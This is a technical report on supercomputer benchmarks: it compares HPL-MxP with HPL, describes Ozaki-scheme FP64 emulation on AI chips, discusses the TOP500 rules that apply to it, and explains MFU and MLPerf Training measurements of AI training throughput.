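Aurora's first score, in May 2024, was 10.6 exaflops, and it reached 11.64 that November. The clearest change between the runs was that the program began using the CPUs' matrix units as well as the GPUs'. Speed per node rose by 6.7 percent, which Goto and colleagues treat as the most this change could have contributed. Aurora's operators have not submitted a full-machine run since, because they gave the time to scientific projects.

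### Results and ratios to HPL

TOP500 published these HPL-MxP scores in June 2026. The first four machines had the same HPL scores in November.

| Machine | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | HPL (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 1.809 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 1.012 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 1.353 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 2.198 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4 | 3.3 | 0.135 | 24.4 |

The ratio that TOP500 calls a speedup compares two separate runs, often on different numbers of nodes. Adjusting for node count lowers Aurora's ratio from 11.5 to 11.2. A poor HPL run also raises the ratio. Aurora reached only 51 percent of its listed peak on HPL; at Frontier's 66 percent, its ratio would be 8.9.

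The largest differences come from the chips. The next table uses the listed FP64 peaks and the 16-bit peaks without sparsity.

| Machine | 16-bit peak divided by FP64 peak | Share of 16-bit peak reached on HPL-MxP | Share of FP64 peak reached on HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 4 | 72% | 80% |
| El Capitan | 16 | 39% | 64% |
| CHIE-4 | 61 | 36% | 89% |

TOP500 attributes LineShine's low ratio to a design without dedicated low-precision accelerators. LineShine's chips do have matrix units, but their 16-bit peak is only about a quarter that of El Capitan's chips, while the listed FP64 peaks per chip are almost equal. LineShine used its 16-bit circuits better than the other two machines in the table, but its ratio could hardly have been much higher because its 16-bit peak is only four times its FP64 peak.

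CHIE-4 has the highest ratio mainly because its B200 chips are weak in FP64. CHIE-3, an older SoftBank machine on the TOP500 list, uses H100s. The core counts correspond to 4,088 B200s in CHIE-4 and 2,040 H100s in CHIE-3, so CHIE-4 has twice as many chips but only 10 percent more FP64 peak. On HPL, each H100 averaged 45 teraflops and each B200 only 33. If the B200s had matched the H100s' average, CHIE-4 would have scored 184 petaflops on HPL, and its ratio would have been 18 with the same mixed-precision speed.

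A cluster of 4,088 B300s would have the same 16-bit peak as CHIE-4, but would score only about 4.5 petaflops on HPL if it reached 89 percent of its FP64 peak. If it still reached 3.3 exaflops on HPL-MxP, the ratio of its HPL-MxP score to its HPL score would be more than 700. A high ratio can therefore come from slow FP64 circuits as easily as from fast 16-bit ones, so the HPL-MxP score is a better basis for comparing machines than the ratio.

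### The format CHIE-4 used

SoftBank (2025) presents CHIE-4's result as a measure of "AI computing performance" and does not name the number format used. The score is 36 percent of the machine's 16-bit peak, 18 percent of its FP8 peak and 9 percent of its FP4 peak. El Capitan reached a similar share of its 16-bit peak, 39 percent, so a 16-bit format is the most likely for CHIE-4's run.

The default settings also suggest that the run used FP16, since Nvidia's version of the benchmark uses FP16 as its low-precision format unless the user selects FP8. But an inefficient FP8 run could have produced the same score, so the format remains uncertain.

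### The 16-bit floor

A B200 multiplies FP8 numbers at twice its FP16 rate. Switching the factorization to FP8 can therefore nearly double the score of a large run, even though the problem, the credited operations and the required accuracy stay the same. Nvidia's *Release Notes* show that version 25.09 of its benchmark package added FP4 as well, which has twice the peak rate of FP8 on the B200.

Around November 2025, supercomputer owners began submitting runs in 8-bit floating point (FP8), so the ranking depended partly on who had switched formats. In response, the organisers made 16-bit floating point the lowest precision allowed.

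The 2024 rules had no such minimum and mentioned 16-bit arithmetic only as an example. In September 2025, before the rules adopted this limit, a paper by Dongarra and Luszczek gave FP16 as the minimum precision for the factors, but elsewhere it described the factorization as "likely 16-bit or lower".

The rule refers to the 16-bit format in IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. That format is FP16, since the standard does not include BF16. Yet TOP500 ranked Aurora second in June 2026 with a run that stored its matrix in BF16. The organisers may accept any 16-bit format, or may have left older results in place.

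A reasonable argument against any precision floor is that an FP8 run that passes the check has solved the equations as accurately as the rules require, and in less time. If the purpose is to find the fastest route to an FP64 answer, the intermediate format should not matter.

But FP8 would work on far fewer real problems than its benchmark score suggests, because the benchmark's matrices are designed to work with rough factors. A linear system's condition number limits how much the system can magnify small relative errors. As a rule of thumb, simple refinement converges only if the condition number multiplied by the rounding error of the factors is below 1. FP16 rounding can be off by one part in 2,048, so simple refinement can handle condition numbers up to roughly 2,000. For the more precise kind of FP8, the limit is about 16, and many scientific problems have condition numbers well above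 that. GMRES raises both limits. Requiring at least 16 bits keeps the test closer to what a scientist could use.

### What the score says about a machine

On a large machine, HPL-MxP mostly measures how fast the matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers. The FP64 stage is too short to affect the score much, so strong FP64 circuits help little, and a machine with a lot of low-precision circuitry can score well even if it is slow at ordinary scientific work. Leaving out pivoting also makes the test easier, because it removes much of the communication that slows down HPL.

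El Capitan scores more than twice as high as LineShine on HPL-MxP, but LineShine is ahead on both HPL and HPCG. Anyone who used the HPL-MxP ranking to choose between them for a program that needs FP64 throughout would choose the wrong machine.

According to the HPL-MxP website, the benchmark's organisers are trying to unite scientific computing, which mostly needs 64-bit accuracy, with the fast low-precision hardware built for AI. Dongarra and Luszczek stress that the answer has to pass the same check as in HPL, so the speed does not come from accepting a worse result.

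The technique of factoring the matrix in lower precision predates AI chips. Researchers proposed it when FP32 was typically only twice as fast as FP64. AI chips have made it far more valuable, and HPL-MxP runs have shown that it works on whole supercomputers. Fugaku passed one exaflop on HPL-MxP in 2020, before any machine had done so on HPL.

This is a good case for mixed precision, and for using HPL-MxP to show what it can achieve. A scientist with a large, dense, well-behaved system could use it to get an accurate answer from El Capitan several times sooner. The full factor of 9.2 is optimistic, since a real matrix may need pivoting or more corrections. The score is a poor guide for programs that don't spend most of their time solving such systems.

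### What it leaves out of AI work

SoftBank concluded from CHIE-4's rankings that the system was an outstanding platform for developing large language models. The HPL-MxP score supports part of this claim, because it shows that thousands of chips can work on a single problem and sustain a high speed at 16-bit matrix multiplication.

A program that trains a language model, however, multiplies many separate matrices, usually with thousands of rows instead of millions. Between multiplications, it does calculations that depend more on memory speed. It also has to read training data, combine gradients from many chips and save its progress during runs that often last weeks. HPL-MxP has no equivalent of these tasks, and a passing score doesn't indicate how well a model would learn.

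HPL-MxP doesn't measure performance in FP8 or FP4, which AI developers increasingly use, because its lowest precision is 16-bit. It also includes a final FP64 stage that AI programs don't need. The benchmark doesn't indicate how fast a machine can run a trained model, which often depends on memory speed.

### HPG-MxP, the sparse counterpart

Mixed precision helps far less with sparse systems, which the HPG-MxP (High Performance GMRES Mixed Precision) benchmark tests. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) explains that HPG-MxP, like HPCG, represents simulations limited by memory speed, but allows lower precision inside the solver. On an exascale machine with GPUs, an optimized version that combined FP64 with FP32 achieved a 1.6x speedup.

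The gain is small because memory traffic limits the solver's speed, and FP32 cuts that traffic by half at most. A nonzero matrix entry, including its 4-byte index, takes 12 bytes in FP64 and 8 in FP32, so the memory can deliver 1.5 times as many entries per second. The solver's vectors have no indexes, so their traffic halves, which allows a speedup of up to 2. The measured speedup of 1.6 lies between these two limits.

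Using 16-bit entries would reduce the total further, to 6 bytes, half the FP64 figure. But the index takes 4 bytes whatever the format, so the matrix traffic could never fall below a third of its FP64 size.

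## Double precision emulated on low-precision hardware

Software can build an FP64 matrix product out of many low-precision multiplications, so a chip that is slow at native FP64 can still multiply matrices to double-precision accuracy. Nvidia's Rubin has a native FP64 peak of about 33 teraflops, but Nvidia lists up to 200 teraflops for matrix multiplication with emulation. Unlike the iterative refinement in HPL-MxP, emulation makes each matrix product accurate, so a program can use it without changing its method.

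The usual technique is the Ozaki scheme, which takes its name from Katsuhisa Ozaki of the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan.

### Slices

*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes the original scheme in three steps.

1. *Slice.* The program puts all the numbers in a row of the first matrix on one scale, and does the same for each column of the second. It then cuts every number into short pieces.
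2. *Multiply.* The matrix units multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other. The slices are short enough that neither the products nor their running totals need rounding.
3. *Add.* The program shifts each result to its proper place and adds them all up.

Suppose the hardware can multiply only two-digit whole numbers, and a program has to multiply the row (12.34, 56.78) by the column (43.21, 87.65). The program splits the row into (12, 56) and (34, 78), and the column into (43, 87) and (21, 65).

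| Slices | Result | Scale | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 56) and (43, 87) | 12 × 43 + 56 × 87 = 5,388 | 1 | 5,388 |
| (12, 56) and (21, 65) | 12 × 21 + 56 × 65 = 3,892 | 1/100 | 38.92 |
| (34, 78) and (43, 87) | 34 × 43 + 78 × 87 = 8,248 | 1/100 | 82.48 |
| (34, 78) and (21, 65) | 34 × 21 + 78 × 65 = 5,784 | 1/10,000 | 0.5784 |

The contributions add up to 5,509.9784, which is exactly right.

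Using *S* slices per number takes *S*² multiplications, so two slices take four. Skipping the products that contribute least cuts the count to *S*(*S* + 1)/2. Here that means leaving out the last row, which makes the answer about 0.01 percent too low.

According to Uchino and colleagues, a 53-bit FP64 mantissa needs 11 FP8 slices, so one FP64 matrix multiplication becomes 121 in FP8, or 66 with the shortcut. INT8 slices hold more bits, and seven are enough for many real programs, which brings the count to 49 multiplications, or 28 with the shortcut.

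### Remainders

Ozaki scheme II, from 2025, uses remainders instead of slices. The program picks several whole numbers, called moduli, no two of which share a factor. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a whole number's remainders identify it uniquely within a range whose length equals the product of the moduli.

Slicing needs four multiplications to compute 23 × 34 on hardware that can multiply only single digits. Using the moduli 7, 11 and 13 takes only three. For each modulus, the program replaces each number with its difference, positive or negative, from the nearest multiple of that modulus.

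| Modulus | 23 becomes | 34 becomes | Product | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | -1 | -2 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | -3 | -5 | 15 | 2 |

The only number from 0 to 1,000 with the remainders 5, 1 and 2 is 782, which is the answer.

Each extra modulus adds one matrix multiplication, so the number of multiplications no longer grows with the square of the precision. The product of two 53-bit mantissas needs 106 bits, and 14 moduli that fit INT8 (256, 255, 253 and so on) cover 109 bits. In tests on random matrices, Uchino and colleagues needed 15 or 16 moduli to match the accuracy of seven slices.

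INT8 suits this method well, but Nvidia has cut INT8 speed on the B300 and Rubin, and FP64 speed on the B300. FP8 is still fast on both, but its E4M3 version can hold consecutive whole numbers only from -16 to 16. This means no modulus can exceed 32, and all the usable moduli together cover less than half of the 106 bits.

In March 2026 Uchino and colleagues solved this by splitting each remainder into two FP8 pieces. That would normally take four multiplications per modulus, but Karatsuba multiplication needs only three. For 23 × 34, the three are 2 × 3 = 6, 3 × 4 = 12 and (2 + 3) × (3 + 4) = 35. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 17 tens, so the answer is 600 + 170 + 12 = 782. If the modulus is a perfect square, such as 1,024, one of the four ordinary products drops out, which also leaves three and allows larger moduli.

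| Method | Low-precision multiplications per FP64 multiplication |
|---|---|
| FP8 slices (11) | 66 or 121 |
| FP8 remainders (12 moduli) | 36 |
| INT8 slices (7) | 28 or 49 |
| INT8 remainders (14 moduli) | 14 |

The most accurate mode of the remainder methods needs one more multiplication. Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, treated the choice of moduli as an optimization problem and found an FP8 scheme that needs fewer multiplications than any earlier one. Hoefler also found schemes for FP6 and FP4.

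### Measured speed

In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, all at AMD, timed the open-source library that Uchino's group maintains. AMD sells chips with strong native FP64, but the tests include two Nvidia chips, and many of the results favour emulation. The table gives speeds in teraflops for square matrices with 32,768 rows. The GB300 is the version of the B300 that shares a module with an ordinary processor.

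| Chip | Native FP64 | INT8, 16 moduli | FP8, 12 moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 (2.0 times) | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 36 | 127 (3.5 times) | 67 (1.8 times) |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 9.1 (8.2 times) | 74 (67 times) |

The GB300's 67-fold speedup from emulation is so large mostly because its FP64 circuits are very slow. With emulation, it is about twice as fast as a B200 without emulation. Hoefler got up to 83 times the native speed on a B300.

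Small matrices gain much less, because the conversions take up a larger share of the running time. With 1,024 rows, emulation ran at less than a third of native speed on the B200 and about a sixth on the MI355X, although it was still three to four times faster than native on the GB300. Emulation is also more sensitive to awkward matrix sizes. Going from 4,096 to 4,097 rows on the MI355X could reduce the speed of an emulated multiplication by more than 25 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for a native one.

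Nvidia added Ozaki-II to cuBLAS, its matrix library, in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports up to 175 teraflops on Rubin, 5.5 times the native speed, and up to 147 on the GB200, 3.9 times the native speed. The Rubin result is 88 percent of the 200 teraflops on the data sheet.

Rubin cannot be doing this in INT8. Its INT8 peak is 250 trillion operations a second, and 14 multiplications per product would limit it to about 18 teraflops, less than its native rate. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026), cuBLAS uses a new Rubin format called TI16, which holds whole numbers from -2,047 to 2,047. TI16 can hold larger remainders than INT8, which allows larger moduli, so the program needs fewer of them.

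Whole programs speed up less than their matrix multiplications do. In Nvidia's measurements, a quantum-chemistry calculation ran twice as fast on Rubin and 1.4 times as fast on the GB200. One would expect a factor of two if matrix multiplication had taken about 60 percent of the original run time. A materials-science code called BerkeleyGW sped up more, by a factor of 6.6 on Rubin, partly because its matrices contain complex numbers, which Nvidia has also found a way to multiply using half as many multiplications of real numbers.

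### Accuracy

AMD and Nvidia argued over emulation in January 2026, as TechBriefly's *nvidia rubin gpus 200 teraflops fp64 from software emulation* (2026) reports. Nicholas Malaya, an AMD fellow, said that emulation does well on benchmarks such as HPL but starts to break down on ill-conditioned problems, citing examples from combustion and materials science. Dan Ernst, who directs supercomputing products at Nvidia, replied that studies had found emulation at least as accurate as FP64 matrix hardware.

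The November paper, which Malaya co-wrote, does not support his point about ill-conditioning. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10^17 and found that, with enough moduli, emulated results stayed close to native ones throughout. This doesn't show that either result was accurate, because even native FP64 may be far from the true answer at a condition number of 10^17.

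They did find another weakness, which comes from using one scale for all the numbers in a row or column. Suppose a program keeps four digits and multiplies the row (1, 0.0001) by the column (1, 10,000). The correct answer is 1 + 1 = 2. But 0.0001 is too small to register on the row's scale and becomes zero, as does the 1 on the column's scale. Both products are therefore zero, and the program returns 0.

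Świrydowicz and colleagues took two random matrices, multiplied the columns of one by powers of two between 2^-*m* and 2^*m*, and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same result every time. The emulated product lost some accuracy even at modest *m*, and from about *m* = 34 the overall size of the result was visibly wrong.

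Nvidia says its cuBLAS library guards against this by analysing the inputs to decide whether emulation is safe and how many bits it needs. If emulation isn't safe, the library falls back on native FP64, as Bayraktar (2025), a talk by an Nvidia engineer, also describes. On a B300, however, native FP64 runs at little more than 1 teraflops. The AMD tests used a different library, so they show a weakness of the method but not necessarily of Nvidia's product.

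Malaya also objected that emulation does not fully comply with the IEEE 754 standard, because it can mishandle negative zeros, infinities and the error value NaN ("not a number"). Ernst accepted that there were gaps, but said that Nvidia had added checks for infinities and NaNs and that few scientists care about the sign of a zero. He also argued that ordinary matrix-multiplication programs tend not to follow the standard's rules on the order of operations. The AMD paper gives some support to this last argument. Emulated products were identical to the last bit on all three chips, but native FP64 products differed from chip to chip, especially at high condition numbers.

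### Memory

Emulation needs memory for all the slices or remainders. For matrices with 40,960 rows, the inputs and output take up 37.5 gigabytes, and Świrydowicz and colleagues found that 16 INT8 moduli needed another 83 gigabytes. The B200 ran out of memory at that size. Lockwood notes in *Ozaki scheme* that many scientific programs are already short of memory.

Ernst answered that the overhead applies to only one operation at a time, usually on matrices of a few gigabytes, rather than to the whole program. The extra memory still matters, but it looks manageable because programs can also multiply large matrices in tiles and the software is improving. On the B200, Uchino and colleagues found emulation faster than native FP64 on outputs as small as 2,048 × 2,048, provided the inputs were long enough in the other dimension, so tiling should save a lot of memory without losing the speedup. For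 16,384 rows and 16 moduli, the formula in their March paper gives about 30 gigabytes of extra memory, while AMD measured 13 gigabytes with a July version of the same library.

### Which programs can use it

AMD's best argument is that most scientific programs, unlike HPL, do not spend their time multiplying large dense matrices. Most of their arithmetic runs on a chip's vector units at the native FP64 rate. In January, Malaya estimated that 60 to 70 percent of supercomputer workloads would gain very little from emulation. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X* (Kampman, 2026) reports that by November Malaya and his colleagues put the share that suits emulation at under 10 percent, a figure AMD publicized at that month's SC26 supercomputing conference.

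The 10 percent figure is weakly supported. The paper examined 11 applications and benchmarks, and large dense multiplications dominated only one (9 percent), HPL. The other ten include HPCG and a pure test of memory speed, but none of the 11 is a quantum-chemistry or electronic-structure code of the kind that NVIDIA used. A count of programs also doesn't show how much computer time each one uses. The paper is more convincing about the kinds of calculation that emulation leaves out.

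Whether extra FLOPS would speed up vector-heavy programs depends on the chip. Ernst pointed out that these programs are often limited by memory speed, in which case extra FLOPS would not help. Świrydowicz and colleagues timed 131 pieces of code on AMD's MI350-series chips and estimated how many would switch from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic on newer chips. Their estimate was about 50 on Nvidia's Rubin and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, so the argument counts against AI chips from both companies.

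AMD and Nvidia both now plan chips for simulation. AMD has the MI430X, and Nvidia announced Rubin HPC on 16 November. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, expects Nvidia's chip in 2028. It will have special hardware for fetching scattered data, which suggests that Nvidia also recognizes that faster matrix multiplication cannot help some simulations. Nvidia has not disclosed the chip's FP64 speed.

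### "FP8 is All You Need"

Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, goes further than Nvidia and argues that FP8 emulation could also serve many programs limited by memory. On a B300, for example, the native FP64 circuits limit a grid simulation to about a third of the speed that the memory allows. If a programmer rewrote the grid updates as matrix multiplications and kept all the remainders on the chip, emulation would add no memory traffic. The FP8 units could then easily keep up with the memory, and the simulation would run about three times as fast as in native FP64.

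Matsuoka's speeds for this come from a model. It divides each chip's FP8 peak by 37, the number of multiplications in the most accurate mode, which gives a ceiling for emulated FP64 of 135 teraflops on the B300 and 473 on Rubin. The estimate for large dense matrices on Rubin is about 235 teraflops, because the chip also has to convert the inputs into remainders. Matsuoka added the conversion time to the model after a review by three Nvidia engineers, and has left measuring it and the model's other unknowns to a later paper.

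Measurements by others partly test the model. AMD measured 74 teraflops on the GB300, which is 55 percent of the model's ceiling for that chip. Nvidia measured 175 teraflops on Rubin, or 37 percent of the ceiling, but used integers, so the result does not directly test the FP8 claim. Both results are for dense matrices, while the disputed part of the thesis concerns everything except dense matrices.

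Matsuoka also lists exceptions. With present conversion overhead, multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, the main step in HPCG, works better on the native circuits. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many physics codes depend on, would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300 for a grid with 1,024 points a side, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. The paper proposes hardware changes that would close most of that gap. For the programs people run today, AMD's position is therefore more accurate than the paper's title. The claim about rewritten programs is still a projection because no one has timed them.

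### The TOP500 rule

An HPL run spends almost all its time multiplying dense matrices, which is where emulation works best. At the speeds AMD measured, 100,000 GB300s could multiply matrices at 0.11 exaflops natively and 7.4 exaflops with emulation, more than three times LineShine's winning HPL score. An actual HPL run would be slower, but emulation could still change the order of the list.

TOP500's rules exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". This covers both INT8 and TI16, since they are integer formats. Nvidia's own HPL program uses INT8 for its emulation option, according to *Nvidia and fp64*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

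It is less clear whether the rules exclude FP8 emulation, because FP8 units do floating-point arithmetic. One could argue that the scheme is effectively integer arithmetic, since it uses those units only to multiply whole numbers from -16 to 16. A better reason to exclude it is that the rule requires (2/3)*n*³ "double point floating point operations". An FP8 run would fall far short of that count because it would do most of its multiplications in 8 bits. The ban on low-precision solutions does not settle the matter, since it mentions only methods that then refine the answer iteratively.

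The rule as a whole probably excludes FP8 emulation, but the sentence about emulation does not. TOP500 does not appear to have ruled on the question in 2026, and there seems to have been no public dispute about it. Adding "or low-precision floating-point" to the sentence would settle the question.

### Operations executed or operations replaced

"FP64 FLOPS" can mean the FP64 operations a chip executes per second or, under emulation, the number a native FP64 program would have needed, divided by the time the emulated program took. The GB300's 74 teraflops in matrix multiplication is the second kind of figure. The chip used 36 FP8 multiplications for each FP64 one, so it was executing about 2,700 trillion FP8 operations a second.

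Counting the FP64 operations that emulation replaces is fair to a scientist who wants a matrix product and does not care how the chip computes it. The resulting speed also depends on how much accuracy the programmer requests. On the B200, reducing the number of INT8 moduli from 16 to 12 raises the speed from 127 to 161 teraflops but preserves only about 47 of FP64's 53 bits of precision.

Comparisons between chips can mislead whether they use native or emulated figures. AMD (2026) projected more than 200 teraflops of native FP64 for the MI430X and called it over six times as fast as Rubin. That is true relative to Rubin's native 33 teraflops, but the MI430X has almost no lead over Rubin's emulated 200. The comparison with Rubin's native figure suits a fluid-flow code that runs on the vector units, and the comparison with its emulated figure suits a code that multiplies large dense matrices.

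## Benchmarks and utilization measures for AI training

A chip training a language model usually does useful arithmetic at less than half its peak rate for the number format in use. Its matrix units fall short of their peak even on large multiplications, and it spends time converting numbers, exchanging data with other chips and waiting. Developers report the percentage of peak that remains after these losses as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, rather than measuring FLOPS.

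### Matrix multiplication below peak

*FP8 GEMM Optimization on AMD CDNA4 Architecture* reports that AMD's MI355X reached about 3,130 teraflops when AMD's own library multiplied two FP8 matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. That is 62 percent of the chip's FP8 peak of 5,033 teraflops. A simple program that repeatedly fetched the same numbers from memory reached only 1.15 teraflops, on matrices half as wide.

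Nvidia's chips also fall short of their peak rates. In AMD's emulation tests, the GB300 reached 2,700 trillion FP8 operations a second, a little over half its peak of 5,000 trillion, although the measurement includes the time spent converting the inputs. In the same tests, AMD's MI355X reached 84 percent of its peak in native FP64, so the shortfall tends to be larger in lower-precision formats.

One cause is power, because a data-sheet peak assumes a high clock speed and a chip that reaches its power limit has to slow down. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) includes a comparison by KRAI, a British benchmarking company, of two Nvidia chips with the same 16-bit and FP8 peaks. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700. The same training task took 30 to 35 percent longer on the GH200s, and KRAI attributes most of the difference to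 power. The two systems also had different numbers of chips per node, which may have contributed.

Memory speed is another cause, especially when one of the matrices is narrow. The B300 can do 4,500 trillion FP8 operations and fetch 8 trillion bytes from memory each second, so it needs about 560 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Multiplying a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights by the data for 256 tokens takes 34 billion operations and moves about 73 million bytes (with a 16-bit output), or about 470 operations per byte. Memory would limit the chip to 83 percent of its peak. With 8,192 tokens, memory would no longer be the limit.

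Shorter formats also add work, because the program has to find scale factors and convert the numbers before multiplying them. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* gives the total time a B300 spends on the matrix multiplications of a 24-layer model, including conversion.

| Format | Time (milliseconds) | Speed relative to BF16 | Peak relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 306 | 1 | 1 |
| MXFP8 | 216 | 1.42 | 2 |
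| NVFP4 | 155 | 1.98 | 6 |

On paper, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16 on this chip. In the test it was twice as fast.

### Communication, waiting and restarts

Training a large model takes many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every layer that uses experts. Developers also divide a large model's layers into stages on different chips, like an assembly line, and the slowest stage holds up the others.

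In June 2026, NVIDIA published the gains from reducing these losses in DeepSeek-V3 training. Doing arithmetic while the experts' data was in transit made training 8 percent faster. Balancing the stages added 4 percent, and a faster way of routing tokens to experts added 5 percent. Together with other software changes, these raised the GB300's throughput from 1,298 to 1,648 teraflops per chip in three months, a gain of 27 percent.

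Adding chips tends to make the losses larger. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 to a benchmark's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The first doubling made training 1.79 times as fast, and the second 1.53 times. Four times as many chips therefore gave 2.7 times the speed, an efficiency of 69 percent, though the company calls this near-linear scaling. The network may not cause all of the loss, because larger clusters often process more tokens per training step and may then need more tokens in total to reach the same quality.

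Failures also interrupt long runs. After each one, the program has to reload its last saved state and get back up to speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that these slow restarts caused a loss of about a seventh of the average training speed. The average covers only the steps the program executed, so any idle time would be a further loss.

### How to calculate MFU

MFU compares the arithmetic that a training run needs with what the hardware could do at peak:

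MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOPS per chip)

The usual approximation for training FLOP per token is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

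Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 run on the GB300 has all the figures needed.

1. *FLOP per token.* The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). Six times 37 billion is 222 billion FLOP.
2. *Useful speed.* Each chip processed 6,338 tokens a second. 6,338 × 222 billion = 1,407 teraflops.
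3. *Share of peak.* The GB300's 16-bit peak is 2,500 teraflops, so MFU is 56 percent.

Nvidia gives the speed per chip, so the number of chips in the formula is one. A cluster of 1,024 chips, each running at the same rate, would process 6.5 million tokens a second and have a peak 1,024 times as high, so the percentage would be the same.

However, the run did much of its arithmetic in FP8, and the GB300's FP8 peak is 5,000 teraflops. MFU is 28 percent when measured against that peak, although the run processes the same number of tokens per second.

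Nvidia's figure of 1,648 teraflops is 17 percent higher than this estimate, probably because the six-times rule leaves out DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction layer and some of its attention calculation. Using Nvidia's figure, MFU is 66 percent measured against the 16-bit peak or 33 percent against the FP8 peak.

### Recomputed operations

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) also counts operations that the program repeats. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all can take more memory than the chips have, so many programs discard some and recalculate them later. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, it does about eight operations per parameter instead of six, so its HFU is a third higher than its MFU.

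A higher HFU does not always mean faster training. For example, a program that recomputes everything and has an HFU of 52 percent has an MFU of 39 percent. If another program recomputes nothing and has an HFU of 45 percent, its MFU is also 45 percent. The second program trains 15 percent faster despite its lower HFU.

MFU is the better guide to progress, while HFU is more useful for checking whether the chips are idle. Extra memory can raise MFU by making recomputation unnecessary. NVIDIA gives this as one reason the GB300 trains faster than the GB200.

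### Recent MFU figures

In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GB200s in BF16 and two FP4 formats, which differ in their scale factors. Because the chip and model are the same, the results separate the effect of the format from the effect of the utilization denominator.

| Training run | Format | Tokens per second per chip | MFU, 16-bit peak | MFU, peak of the format used |
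|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GB200 | BF16 | 18,800 | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, GB200, Nvidia's software | NVFP4 | 27,600 | 64% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B, GB200, Hu's software | MXFP4 | 37,200 | 86% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300, Nvidia's count | mostly FP8 | 6,338 | 66% | 33% |

Hu reports the 86 percent figure, and the other Llama percentages are calculated from the token rates. The MXFP4 program trained about twice as fast as the BF16 one. Its model FLOPS utilization (MFU) was therefore about double the BF16 program's when calculated against the 16-bit peak, but about half when calculated against the MXFP4 peak.

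Dividing by the 16-bit peak makes MFU proportional to training speed in any format, so the FP4 program's higher speed is easy to see. But the result is no longer a true utilization, and a slightly faster FP4 program would score above 100 percent. Dividing by the FP4 peak shows that more than three-quarters of the chip's FP4 capacity goes unused. Analysts who use MFU to estimate a run's total compute need to know which peak the developer used.

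The MXFP4 run was faster, but it finished with a training loss (a measure of prediction error) 2.1 percent higher than the BF16 run's. MFU does not reflect this difference, because every token counts equally, however much the model learned from it.

A third possible denominator is a combined peak that reflects the mix of formats in a run. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes a training program for consumer graphics chips, lists 39.2 billion operations in FP8 and 3.9 billion in BF16 for a model with 7 billion parameters. If FP8 is twice as fast, the ideal running time falls from 43.1 units to 39.2 / 2 + 3.9 = 23.5, so the combined peak is 1.83 times the BF16 peak. The measured speedup from FP8 on large models was about 1.5 times. This method gives the fairest utilization figure, but it requires a breakdown of operations that few developers publish.

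*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a model FLOPS utilization (MFU) of 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives only 21 percent for steady training on B300s, or 18 percent with the slow restarts. Both Beam figures are measured against the 16-bit peak and leave out recomputation. Beam, like DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Nvidia's figure for DeepSeek-V3 on the same basis is three times as high, but its engineers had spent months tuning the software for that one model. A new cluster may not match its maker's best figure.

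### MLPerf Training

*MLPerf Training*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast systems train models to a target quality. MLCommons sets the tasks and targets, and each entrant chooses the number format. In the June 2026 round, CoreWeave used MXFP8 for DeepSeek-V3, and AMD used MXFP4 for two Llama tasks. Cisco used FP8 on Nvidia chips and a mixture of BF16 and MXFP4 on AMD chips.

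The latest round came out on 16 November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin chips reached the target in the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for 1,024 GB300s, which makes Rubin 1.94 times as fast. Rubin's peak is 1.6 times the GB300's in 16-bit formats, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8, so none of these ratios would have predicted the result accurately. On the other six tasks, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

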